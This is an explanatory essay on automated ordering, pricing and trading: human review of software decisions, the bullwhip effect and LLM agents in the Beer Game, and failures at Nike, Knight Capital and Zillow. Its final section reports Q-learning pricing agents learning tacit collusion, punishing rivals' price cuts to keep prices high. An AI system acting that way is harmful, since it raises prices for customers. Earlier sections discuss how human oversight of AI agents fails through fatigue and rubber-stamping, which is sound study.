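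Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who know that help is usually available may search less carefully, then search carefully again once the help is permanently gone. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect reduced motivation and focus, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. If so, the doctors still have the skill but don't fully use it. That would be little help to a stock manager, who keeps using the ordering software just as the Polish doctors kept using AI.

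Neither study covers people who never learned the work by hand. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, skills that later generations wouldn't have. Amazon's first auditors of automated buying knew what a sensible order looked like because they had placed orders themselves, but their successors may have to learn this some other way.

### Why samples and exception rules miss errors

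Few firms will employ 12 people to find two errors a day. A firm can instead check a random sample, or set the software to pass on only unusual cases. Dan Leiva, an AI consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, would let an agent route packages by itself but have a person review any shipping return it flags as an exception.

Suppose the distributor samples 100 orders a day. One person can check them in five hours, but she will see only one in 20 of the system's errors, or about one every ten working days. The sample is more useful for measuring the system than for catching its mistakes. If a corrupted data feed makes 5 per cent of orders wrong, she can expect to find five on the first day, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none. If the error rate only doubles, from one in 1,000 orders to two, she will find about two errors in ten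 days instead of one, and would need months to distinguish that from chance.

An exception rule directs her attention better when the error makes an order look unusual. A rule that flags any order more than 20 per cent above or below the previous one will catch an order for 1,090 lasagnes that should have been 109. But if the supplier switches from cases of six to cases of 12 and nobody updates the software, it will order 18 cases as usual and twice as many lasagnes will arrive. The rule won't flag the order because it uses the same wrong case size as the ordering software.

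The rule also misses gradual errors. If empty shelves lead the software to cut an order by 3 per cent a day, no single cut comes near the limit, but after 20 days the order is down by 46 per cent. Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She recommended alarms for rare failures, but asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working.

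Flagging more orders can reduce the number of errors a reviewer catches, because her time is limited. Suppose the rule sends her 40 orders a day, including one of the two errors, and she catches that error 80 per cent of the time. A broader rule sends her 400, including an average of 1.5 errors, which leaves her 72 seconds for each order in an eight-hour day. If she now catches only 30 per cent of the errors, she finds 0.45 a day, down from 0.8. The catch rates are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about coding agents: a system that asks for approval more often can be less safe, because people tire.

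Exception rules also recreate Bainbridge's original problem. The reviewer handles sales promotions, shortages and strange returns, but she no longer places ordinary orders and so can't learn what is normal from placing them.

### Blame without control

Suppose the order for 18 cases did reach a reviewer, among 400 others that day, and she approved it after a minute. The log would show her name and when she approved the order, but not that nobody had updated the case size or that her employer gave her 72 seconds per order.

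In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish examined several prominent accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. She argued that responsibility may fall on a person who had only limited control over what the system did. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

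Elish chose well-known accidents, so her cases can't show how often this happens in ordinary offices. Some supervisors are also partly to blame, such as a manager who had ten minutes, the right data and a working cancel button but approved the order without looking. A useful test is whether another competent person with the same time and information would probably have caught the error. If not, disciplining the reviewer won't prevent another error, and may make one more likely if the firm then considers the matter closed and doesn't correct the case size.

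Dissanayake and colleagues also conclude that giving someone final approval is not enough to make them meaningfully responsible. Most of their participants had checked the code in some way before handing it over, so they would have looked like diligent supervisors in a log.

### What makes supervision work better

After the first three tasks in the same experiment, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. In the second round, participants fixed 51.4 per cent of the silent errors, up from 27.8 per cent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they got better at recognising the error. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since everyone received the feedback. Even so, a firm could easily copy this by telling reviewers which of the orders they approved turned out badly.

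Knowledge of the work seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1 per cent of the silent errors and beginners 16.7 per cent, though the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A firm that replaces its experienced buyers with people trained mainly to operate the software may therefore get worse supervision.

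The evidence for better displays is weaker. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps, people missed small but important errors. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. The time saved is useful, but the added confidence could be harmful if it leads people to stop checking sooner.

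Selective review can save a lot of labour if the system identifies its own doubtful cases well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would miss. On 2,000 orders a day, a gap that size would be 192 orders, or nearly ten hours of checking.

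Firms can also plant known errors among the orders and see whether reviewers catch them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. If each reviewer gets one planted error a day, she sees an error daily instead of every six days, and the firm learns how many she misses. Bainbridge thought artificially raising the failure rate was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. A firm can largely avoid this loss of trust by telling reviewers that it plants errors and removing any they miss before the orders go out. The harder problem is that planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of faults somebody has already thought of.

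Regular practice is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator time where that was impractical, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. After the doctors began using AI, they still did nearly half their colonoscopies without it, and their detection rate fell anyway, though the fall may not have been real.

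A simulator for ordering would at least be cheap. A manager could see the data from a week last year, place her orders, and then find out what customers bought. Amazon's forecasting team tested its formulas on old orders in a similar way. But a simulator can't include faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

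Reviewers also need to be free to act on what they find. Leiva argues that they must be able to stop a system without being penalized, because otherwise nobody will stop one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that the person who oversees the output should not benefit from its approval.

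## Automated ordering and the amplification of errors along a supply chain

Companies in a supply chain treat the orders they receive as evidence of what customers want, so one mistake can grow as it moves from company to company, even if nobody makes another. If a supermarket reviewer approves twice as many lasagnes as the shops need, the factory that receives the order can't tell it from a real rise in demand. The factory's own software may then order twice as much pasta and packaging, plus some extra stock in case the rise continues.

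Executives at Procter & Gamble named this growth the bullwhip effect after looking at orders for Pampers nappies. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and sales in shops fluctuated only moderately. Distributors' orders varied much more, and P&G's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more, as Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) recount in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*.

### The Beer Game

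Researchers often study the effect with the Beer Game, a role-playing exercise from MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, each player receives an order from the stage below, ships what she can, and decides how much to order from the stage above. The factory player decides how much to brew. Players may not discuss their orders, only the retailer sees customer demand, and beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each week, players are charged $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case they owe.

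Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 supply-chain games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, with no other disturbance. The factory's weekly orders reached an average peak of 32 cases, so an increase of four cases at the shop became an increase of 28 at the factory. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman had tuned to the game.

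The players' main mistake was forgetting what they had already ordered. Sterman fitted a rule to each player's decisions and found that, on average, players took account of only 34 per cent of the beer on its way to them. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come yet. One factory player ordered about two-thirds of what he was short of, three weeks in a row, before any of it arrived. His orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and he later had 69 unwanted cases. A factory player in another game faced equally extreme orders from her distributor but counted all the beer on its way to her, and her orders swung less than the distributor's.

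Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they typically drew it rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. Many were shocked to learn that demand had hardly changed. A manager who makes this mistake will try to improve her forecasts, but Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast won't stop someone from ordering too much if they ignore the orders that haven't arrived yet.

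Software can easily account for stock already on order, since the quantity is recorded in a database. It also applies its rule the same way every week. When Sterman replaced the players with rules he had fitted to their decisions, including their tendency to forget stock on order, costs fell by about 5 per cent.

People may also keep overreacting when they have better information. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran an experiment in which they removed the usual operational causes of the bullwhip effect and told every player how demand was distributed, but the effect still occurred. So there is a good argument for automating these orders, but automation removes only the part of the problem caused by human error.

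### Sensible rules that still produce swings

Lee and colleagues argue that perfectly rational managers would also produce a bullwhip effect, because of how supply chains work. One cause is forecasting. In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how much it contributes, and they explain the result in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*.

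Suppose a shop forecasts daily demand by averaging its sales over the last p days. Its lead time is L days, so it aims to have L days' worth of forecast demand in stock or on order. Each day it orders enough to replace what it sold, plus or minus any change in that target. When a new day enters the average, an old day drops out, and the target changes by L/p times the difference between them. The order is therefore

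(1 + L/p) × the latest day's sales − (L/p) × the sales of the day that dropped out.

If sales on different days are independent, the variance of the orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of sales, which multiplies out to

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

This is a lower bound for shops that also adjust their safety stock as they go. With a lead time of two days and a five-day average, it comes to 2.12, meaning that orders vary more than twice as much as sales.

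The table shows how one busy day affects four stages that all use this rule. The shop normally sells 100 lasagnes a day, but on that day it sells 110.

| Stage | Highest and lowest order if each stage sees only the orders it receives | Highest and lowest order if every stage sees the shop's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 114 and 96 | 114 and 96 |
| Wholesaler | 120 and 89 | 118 and 92 |
| Distributor | 127 and 76 | 122 and 88 |
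| Factory | 138 and 56 | 126 and 84 |

Ten extra sales eventually lead the factory to order 38 per cent more than usual and then, a few days later, 44 per cent less. With random demand, Chen and colleagues' lower bound for the variance of orders after four stages that share no information is 2.12 to the fourth power, or about 20 times the variance of sales. The true figure in this example is closer to 38 times, because a large order at one stage leads to a small one five days later, and the next stage amplifies both. If the shop shares its sales data with every stage, the figure falls to 9.3, but orders still swing because each stage adjusts its own stock whenever the forecast changes.

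This creates a problem for the reviewers described in the previous section. A rule that flags any change of more than 20 per cent would pick out the distributor's order for 127, but the reviewer would find that the average, the target and the arithmetic were all correct. She could refuse the order, but she would have no obvious reason to, and she would run short if the extra demand turned out to be real.

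The more promising changes are to the rule itself. A 20-day average would lower the figure for one stage to 1.22 and the bound for four stages to about 2.2, though the software would take four times as long to adjust fully to a lasting change in demand. Halving the lead time to one day, with the five-day average, would lower the four-stage bound to 4.8. But unless one company owns the whole chain or its members agree to coordinate, each member controls only its own part of the process that produces the swings, and the factory cannot change how the shop forecasts.

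Lee and colleagues identify three other causes, and software can contribute to each. The first is ordering in batches. Suppose 30 companies each use ten units a day and order once a month. If they order on different days, their supplier gets one order for 300 units every day. If all their planning software runs on the first of the month, the supplier gets orders for 9,000 units that day and nothing for the next 29. The second is price promotions, which have a similar effect because buyers stock up while the price is low and then stop ordering until they use up the surplus.

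Shortages can also inflate orders. If a manufacturer fills only half of each order during a shortage, a buyer who needs 100 units does best to order 200. When Hewlett-Packard had to ration its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and its managers couldn't tell how much of the increase was real demand. Many resellers cancelled their orders when the rationing ended, leaving HP with millions of dollars in costs for excess stock and unnecessary capacity. An automated system set to keep shelves full could learn to inflate its orders in the same way, even if nobody decided to mislead the supplier.

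### Language-model agents in all four roles

A forecasting formula always gives the same order for the same data, but a language model may order eight cases one time and 20 the next. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles in the Beer Game to AI agents to see how this variation affects a supply chain.

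Each week, an agent saw its own stock, its backlog, the latest order it had received and a few similar facts, and replied with a quantity to order. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all, who had played under the same conditions. They excluded one result, 208,920, as an anomaly.

In the 20-week game, the student teams' costs averaged 3,207. Agents using GPT-4o mini, an older model, had costs of 7,093, while those using the newer GPT-5 mini had costs of 2,142. The best set-up, a small Qwen model with a spending limit and information about current customer demand, had costs of 652, about 80 per cent less than the students. Long and colleagues identify this model as Qwen-3 4B in their text but as Qwen2.5 3B in their detailed results, so it isn't certain which one produced the 652 result.

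The comparison with the average team overstates the agents' advantage, because a few very costly games raised the students' average cost. The median team's cost was 1,735, and seven of the 11 teams did better than GPT-5 mini's average without help. The agents' best set-up still beat the median team by 62 per cent and the best team by 6 per cent.

The comparison with students is also of limited use to most large companies, which would be choosing between AI agents and conventional ordering software. Sterman's tuned rule seems to have done better than the agents. Its costs were a tenth of his average team's, while the agents' costs were a fifth of the student teams'. But he chose the rule's settings to suit the game, and his games ran longer. Long and colleagues didn't test their agents against such a rule, so their results give a company with good ordering software little reason to replace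 it.

The agents were also sensitive to the wording of the goal. When Long and colleagues changed the instruction from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. The researchers describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible, but their detailed results show GPT-5 mini's costs rising by 22 per cent and the Qwen model's by 70 per cent. An owner who changes a cost in the newsvendor formula can work out how the order will change, but with a language model she has to test the new wording to find out its effect.

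The effect of extra information was similarly unpredictable. Telling the agents what customers were currently buying reduced costs by between 7 and 38 per cent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Information about beer already on its way, which Sterman's players had badly neglected, helped the agents little and often made the swings larger.

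### When identical runs come out differently

Long and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times, for 25 weeks, with the same customer demand every time. The table shows the spread of the results, which is the standard deviation of total cost as a percentage of the average. The last two rows show the effect of a budget and of extra training.

| Agents | Average cost | Worst run | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
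| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A real company experiences only one of these runs. If GPT-5 mini placed its orders for half a year and the costs came to 3,000, its managers couldn't tell whether the result came from a good system or from luck. To find out, they would have to run the system many times in a simulation, ideally before giving it any authority.

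A system with a small spread can still perform poorly. Among the models without any help, GPT-4o mini had the smallest spread, at 13 per cent, but its costs were consistently high.

Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip." The ordinary bullwhip effect compares a company's orders from week to week within one run. Agent bullwhip compares the orders that the same agent places in the same week of different runs. If q is the order that stage k places in week t of run r, they calculate its variance across the runs:

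σ²(k, t) = Var over r of q(k, t, r).

Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance is larger at one stage than at the stage below it, or when it grows from one week to the next at the same stage. Suppose in week 15 of four runs the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, while the factory orders 0, 10, 20 and 50. The variance is 0.5 for the retailer and 350 for the factory. In the real runs, the retailer's orders also differed little, the distributor's and factory's differed most, and the differences widened over time. An agent that orders slightly more in week 6 has more stock in week 9, so it faces a different decision from then on.

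An agent's orders can vary because demand varies or because the agent decides differently in the same circumstances. Long and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

Var(q) = Var(average order given demand) + average of Var(order given demand).

For example, suppose demand is equally likely to be low or high. The agent orders an average of 8 cases when demand is low and 12 when it is high, and its orders vary around each average with a variance of 9. The total variance of its orders is 13, of which 4 is demand-driven (the variance of 8 and 12) and 9 is decision-driven. Better information about customers could remove at most the demand-driven 4. Ordering software that applies a fixed formula has no decision-driven variance, so a company that replaces it with a language model adds a source of variation.

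To isolate this second part, the researchers kept customer demand at four cases every week. The agents' orders still differed between runs, and the differences were larger closer to the factory and grew over time.

Long and colleagues also analysed a simplified chain in which each agent follows an ordinary stock rule with some random error. An error made in one week raises that week's order and lowers the next one, so it counts twice. If each agent's error has a variance of 1, each agent adds 2 to the variance of orders, and every stage above it multiplies the variance it receives by a factor greater than one. Smoother forecasts can bring this factor close to one, which would almost eliminate the ordinary bullwhip effect, but the variance at the fourth stage would still be at least 8. Language models don't necessarily follow this rule, as Long and colleagues acknowledge, but the calculation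 shows why small random errors are a concern in a long chain.

### Votes, budgets and training

A common remedy for random answers is to ask the model the same question many times and use its most frequent reply. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 replies for every order, but the runs still differed widely. They conclude that the model lacks a stable way of managing stock. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects beer that is already on its way, so asking again repeats the same faulty reasoning.

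That explanation is incomplete, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would produce identical runs. In some situations, the model's replies are probably also split almost evenly between two orders. Suppose it would order eight cases in 52 per cent of its replies and 20 cases in the other 48 per cent. In a vote of 100 replies, the 20-case order would still win about a third of the time. Once that has happened in one run and not in another, the stocks differ, so later votes in the two runs are based on different information.

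Giving each agent a fixed budget worked much better. It prevented the huge orders agents tended to place after running out of stock. In the 20-week game, this reduced costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. It made only a 3 per cent difference to the Qwen model, which was already performing well. Over 25 weeks, however, a budget reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of its worst run by 45 per cent.

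The researchers set the 25-week limit at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A company would have to estimate that demand, and could set the limit too high to prevent a ruinous order or too low to let the agent respond to a real surge in sales.

Training produced the largest improvement. Long and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that led to good results. They simulated groups of games with random demand and compared the costs that followed each order with those that followed the same role's orders in the same week of the other games. If the costs were lower, the training made that kind of order more likely. All four roles used a single model, so what it learned as the factory also affected how it ordered as the retailer. In the standard game, the trained model's average cost was 40 per cent lower than the untrained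 model's, and its worst run cost less than half as much.

When the researchers gave each role a separate model and trained it only on that role's experience and costs, the agents did worse than untrained ones. Long and colleagues attributed this to the lack of information about costs across the whole chain. But in the version that worked best, they had also judged each order by the costs of the agent that placed it, so sharing one model may have mattered more than sharing the costs. Four independent companies would find either kind of sharing difficult, because they would have to pool their data or their training with the same customers and suppliers they bargain with over prices. A company that used a closed model such as GPT-5 mini couldn't retrain it in this way, so the company would have to rely on limits on spending or order size.

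These results come from a very simple simulation, in which one product passed through four companies in a line and nobody could cancel an order, switch suppliers or phone the factory. Real managers do all of these things when orders look strange. Real chains also have thousands of products and many competing buyers, which could make the swings worse or better. Long and colleagues mostly tested small, cheap models. Newer ones may be steadier, although GPT-5 mini was less consistent than the older GPT-4o mini even though it cut costs by 70 per cent.

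### Nike's new planning system

Companies had trouble with automated planning long before language models existed. Nike cut its profit forecast for the quarter ending in February 2001 from 50–55 cents a share to 34–38 cents. Its chairman, Philip Knight, said that new systems for planning demand and supply had caused "product shortages and excesses as well as late deliveries." Nike had ended up with too many Air Garnett shoes and too few Air Jordans, according to *Nike Rebounds*, an article in CIO, a magazine for technology managers.

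Duplicate orders caused part of the trouble. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit* reports that, after the new system started in the summer of 2000, staff placed some orders in both the old system and the new one. In effect, Nike repeated the Beer Game players' mistake of ordering again what was already on its way. Nike expected to need six to nine months to sell the surplus shoes.

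Slow production made such mistakes hard to correct. Nike's manufacturing cycle was nine months, according to CIO. With a cycle that long, a company may have several more months of shoes in production by the time unsold stock reveals a wrong forecast. CIO also reports that by 1998 Nike had 27 order management systems around the world, all poorly linked to headquarters.

It's less clear how much the software was to blame. Knight complained about what Nike had received for $400 million, but Baseline, another trade publication, found that the forecasting and supply-chain software accounted for only about $40 million of that. Its supplier, i2 Technologies, blamed the way Nike had customised it, and an analyst at the research firm Gartner pointed to i2's lack of experience with clothing and shoes. None of these accounts traces the orders back to Nike's suppliers, so the case is evidence of a costly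 planning failure at Nike but not of a bullwhip effect along its supply chain.

Nike sold 120,000 products in four cycles a year, too many to plan by intuition alone. Roland Wolfram, its head of operations and technology, told CIO that the company still ran its computer models but that people then checked whether the results made sense. Planners relied more on the models for steady sellers such as Air Jordans and more on their own judgement for new or volatile products. Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment at the car parts retailer supports this approach, since merchants' overrides there raised profits only on products whose sales were still growing.

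## What goes wrong when software sets prices and places trades

Nike had months to notice that it was making the wrong shoes, but software that trades shares can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone reads the first warning. When software sets prices, other companies' software may also react to the mistake and make it worse.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new code. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

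The code belonged to a router that filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg without it. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had switched it on.

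Seven servers had the new code and worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working check for when to stop. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders had been filled but didn't send that information to the router, so the router operated without feedback on the orders it sent.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 small customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. The loss came to roughly $10 million a minute. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors also paid or received the wrong prices.

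Knight's staff had several chances to catch the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled," but Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

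Knight's engineers made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which is a sensible first step when a new release seems to have broken something. But this reactivated Power Peg on those servers too. The engineers had full power to overrule the system, but they had to use it before they understood what was wrong, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router from the market.

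The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have prevented this. Knight had also failed to heed a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend drill. It fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

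The Knight case shows how much an ordinary programming error can cost when nothing limits how many times the software repeats it. It provides little evidence about the judgement of AI systems, because Knight's router made no forecasts and learned nothing.

### Zillow's house prices

Zillow runs a popular American property website and publishes automated estimates of what homes are worth. Through its Zillow Offers business, it also bought homes directly from owners and resold them. To make money, it had to predict what each home would later sell for.

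Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. Zillow then reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back (Zillow Group, 2021). On 2 November it decided to close its home-buying business and said it would cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

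A company that buys many homes can tolerate random errors in individual valuations, because overpaying for one home cancels out underpaying for another. But an error in its forecast for the whole market affects every purchase. If prices turn out 3 per cent lower than predicted, the company loses $12,000 on every $400,000 home. It also learns of the error slowly. Zillow was buying three homes for each one it sold, so it had made most of its purchases before it could see how the earlier ones had turned out.

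Software that is right on average can still lead a company to overpay when sellers know more than the company about what they are selling. Suppose a company makes offers on 1,000 homes, each really worth $400,000. Its software values half of them at $428,000 and half at $372,000, and the company offers those amounts. The owners know about problems such as damp and noisy neighbours, so they have a good idea of what their homes are worth. If 400 of them accept the high offers and only 100 accept the low ones, the company pays an average of $16,800 too much on the 500 homes it buys. Economists call this adverse selection, and testing the software on all homes wouldn't reveal it.

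The 7 per cent errors in the example are realistic for a public estimate. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives a median error of 7.26 per cent for homes not on the market and 2.65 per cent for those listed for sale. Zillow's offers may have been more accurate than the estimates on its website. The company blamed its losses on forecasting, and it is unclear how much adverse selection added to them. A shortage of resale capacity had also delayed some sales.

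Even after deciding to close the business, Zillow Group expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The losses on its stock of homes turned out smaller, but the segment containing Zillow Offers still lost $650 million over the year before interest, tax and certain other costs, according to Zillow Group's later results. Zillow's managers did keep a kind of control that Knight's staff lacked that morning. They compared the forecasts with the results, decided they couldn't trust the forecasts, and stopped the software from spending money.

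### Two booksellers and a runaway price

A pricing rule that is harmless alone can also produce absurd prices when it interacts with another. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million each, while used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) recounts how he checked the prices every day and worked out what the sellers' software was doing.

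Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Undercutting a rival slightly is a common way to attract buyers. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered the book from it, so it needed to charge more than profnath.

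Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book costs about $1,080 after ten rounds and $125,000 after 30. It passes $23 million in round 52, less than two months in at one round a day. Prices rise if the product of the two factors is above one and fall if it is below. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17 per cent, the price would have fallen towards zero. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its own rule, because half of the calculation was in the other company's software.

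On 18 April the price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it to $134.97, presumably because someone had noticed. The episode did little damage, since nobody had to buy either copy. A maximum price of $1,000 would have stopped the increases within ten rounds of repricing after the price reached $100.

### The Flash Crash

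On 6 May 2010 a similar loop formed in the American stock market, where participants had to honour the prices. Share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares.

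At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's software was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Tying sales to volume is normally cautious, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

Many of the first buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another, and every sale counted as volume. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the software sells 900 in the next. If the traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, the software sells 1,800, even though no new investor is buying. In one 14-second period, high-frequency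 traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

The same fund company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using a mixture of human traders and software that took account of price and time. This time it took 20 minutes. The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent between 2:41 and 2:45:27, when the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied after the pause and then rose. The selling program continued until 2:51, regardless of price.

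Safety measures contributed to a separate crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but it relied on the others still trading. The systems stopped at about the same time, which removed many of the buyers. Some staff switched to manual trading but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the normal volume. A few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, because the only offers left were token quotes never meant to be used. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

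Researchers and prosecutors have disagreed about the cause of the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records that identified the account behind each trade. It found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by competing with slower traders for the few remaining buyers, but didn't cause it. This broadly supports the regulators' account, but the two aren't independent because the regulators partly relied on an early version of the study.

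In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, accusing him of "spoofing," or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Sarao admitted the following year that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on the day of the crash. His main program's orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The program cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

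Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His orders sat well away from the current price, and they found that such orders had little or no effect on later prices. The large sale and a nervous market were enough to explain the crash. Sarao's admission doesn't contradict this, because he could have added to the imbalance without causing the crash. But Aldrich and colleagues also found that price reports for a major fund had been arriving later and later, and they couldn't tell whether the delay was a cause or a symptom. Nobody outside the firms could inspect the trading programs or rerun the afternoon's trading without one of them.

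### How learning systems come to punish price cuts

The runaway book price helped neither seller. Software that learns from profits could find high prices that benefit the sellers, and keep charging those prices. When such systems hold prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to cooperate, economists call it algorithmic collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed in a simulation how it can arise. Two sellers repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how valuable each price has proved in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices the sellers had charged last time. After each round, the seller updates one entry:

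new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value available next round).

Here α sets how fast the seller learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to the future. At first the sellers often chose prices at random, and over time they relied more on their tables.

Because the table includes future rounds, it can record that a price cut raises profit now but reduces it later. In the main version of the simulation, each unit cost 1 to supply. The profits below are calculated from that version's demand formula.

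| Prices | Seller's profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 0.22 |
| Both charge the price that maximises their joint profit, 1.92 | 0.34 |
| The seller cuts to 1.66 and its rival stays at 1.92 | 0.41 |

A seller that cuts its price from 1.92 earns an extra 0.07 for one round. If the rival then cuts its own price and both spend even one round at the competitive level, the seller loses 0.11. After meeting this response often enough in its experiments, the seller assigns a low value to cutting its price. Its rival has learned the same thing, so both keep their prices high.

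To check that this was happening, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price after the learning had finished. The other seller cut its price in the next round, and both prices then rose back to the old level over several rounds. Nobody had programmed the sellers to punish a price cut or to return to the old price, and they could communicate only through their prices. Across a range of settings, they typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. With four sellers, the share fell to a little over half.

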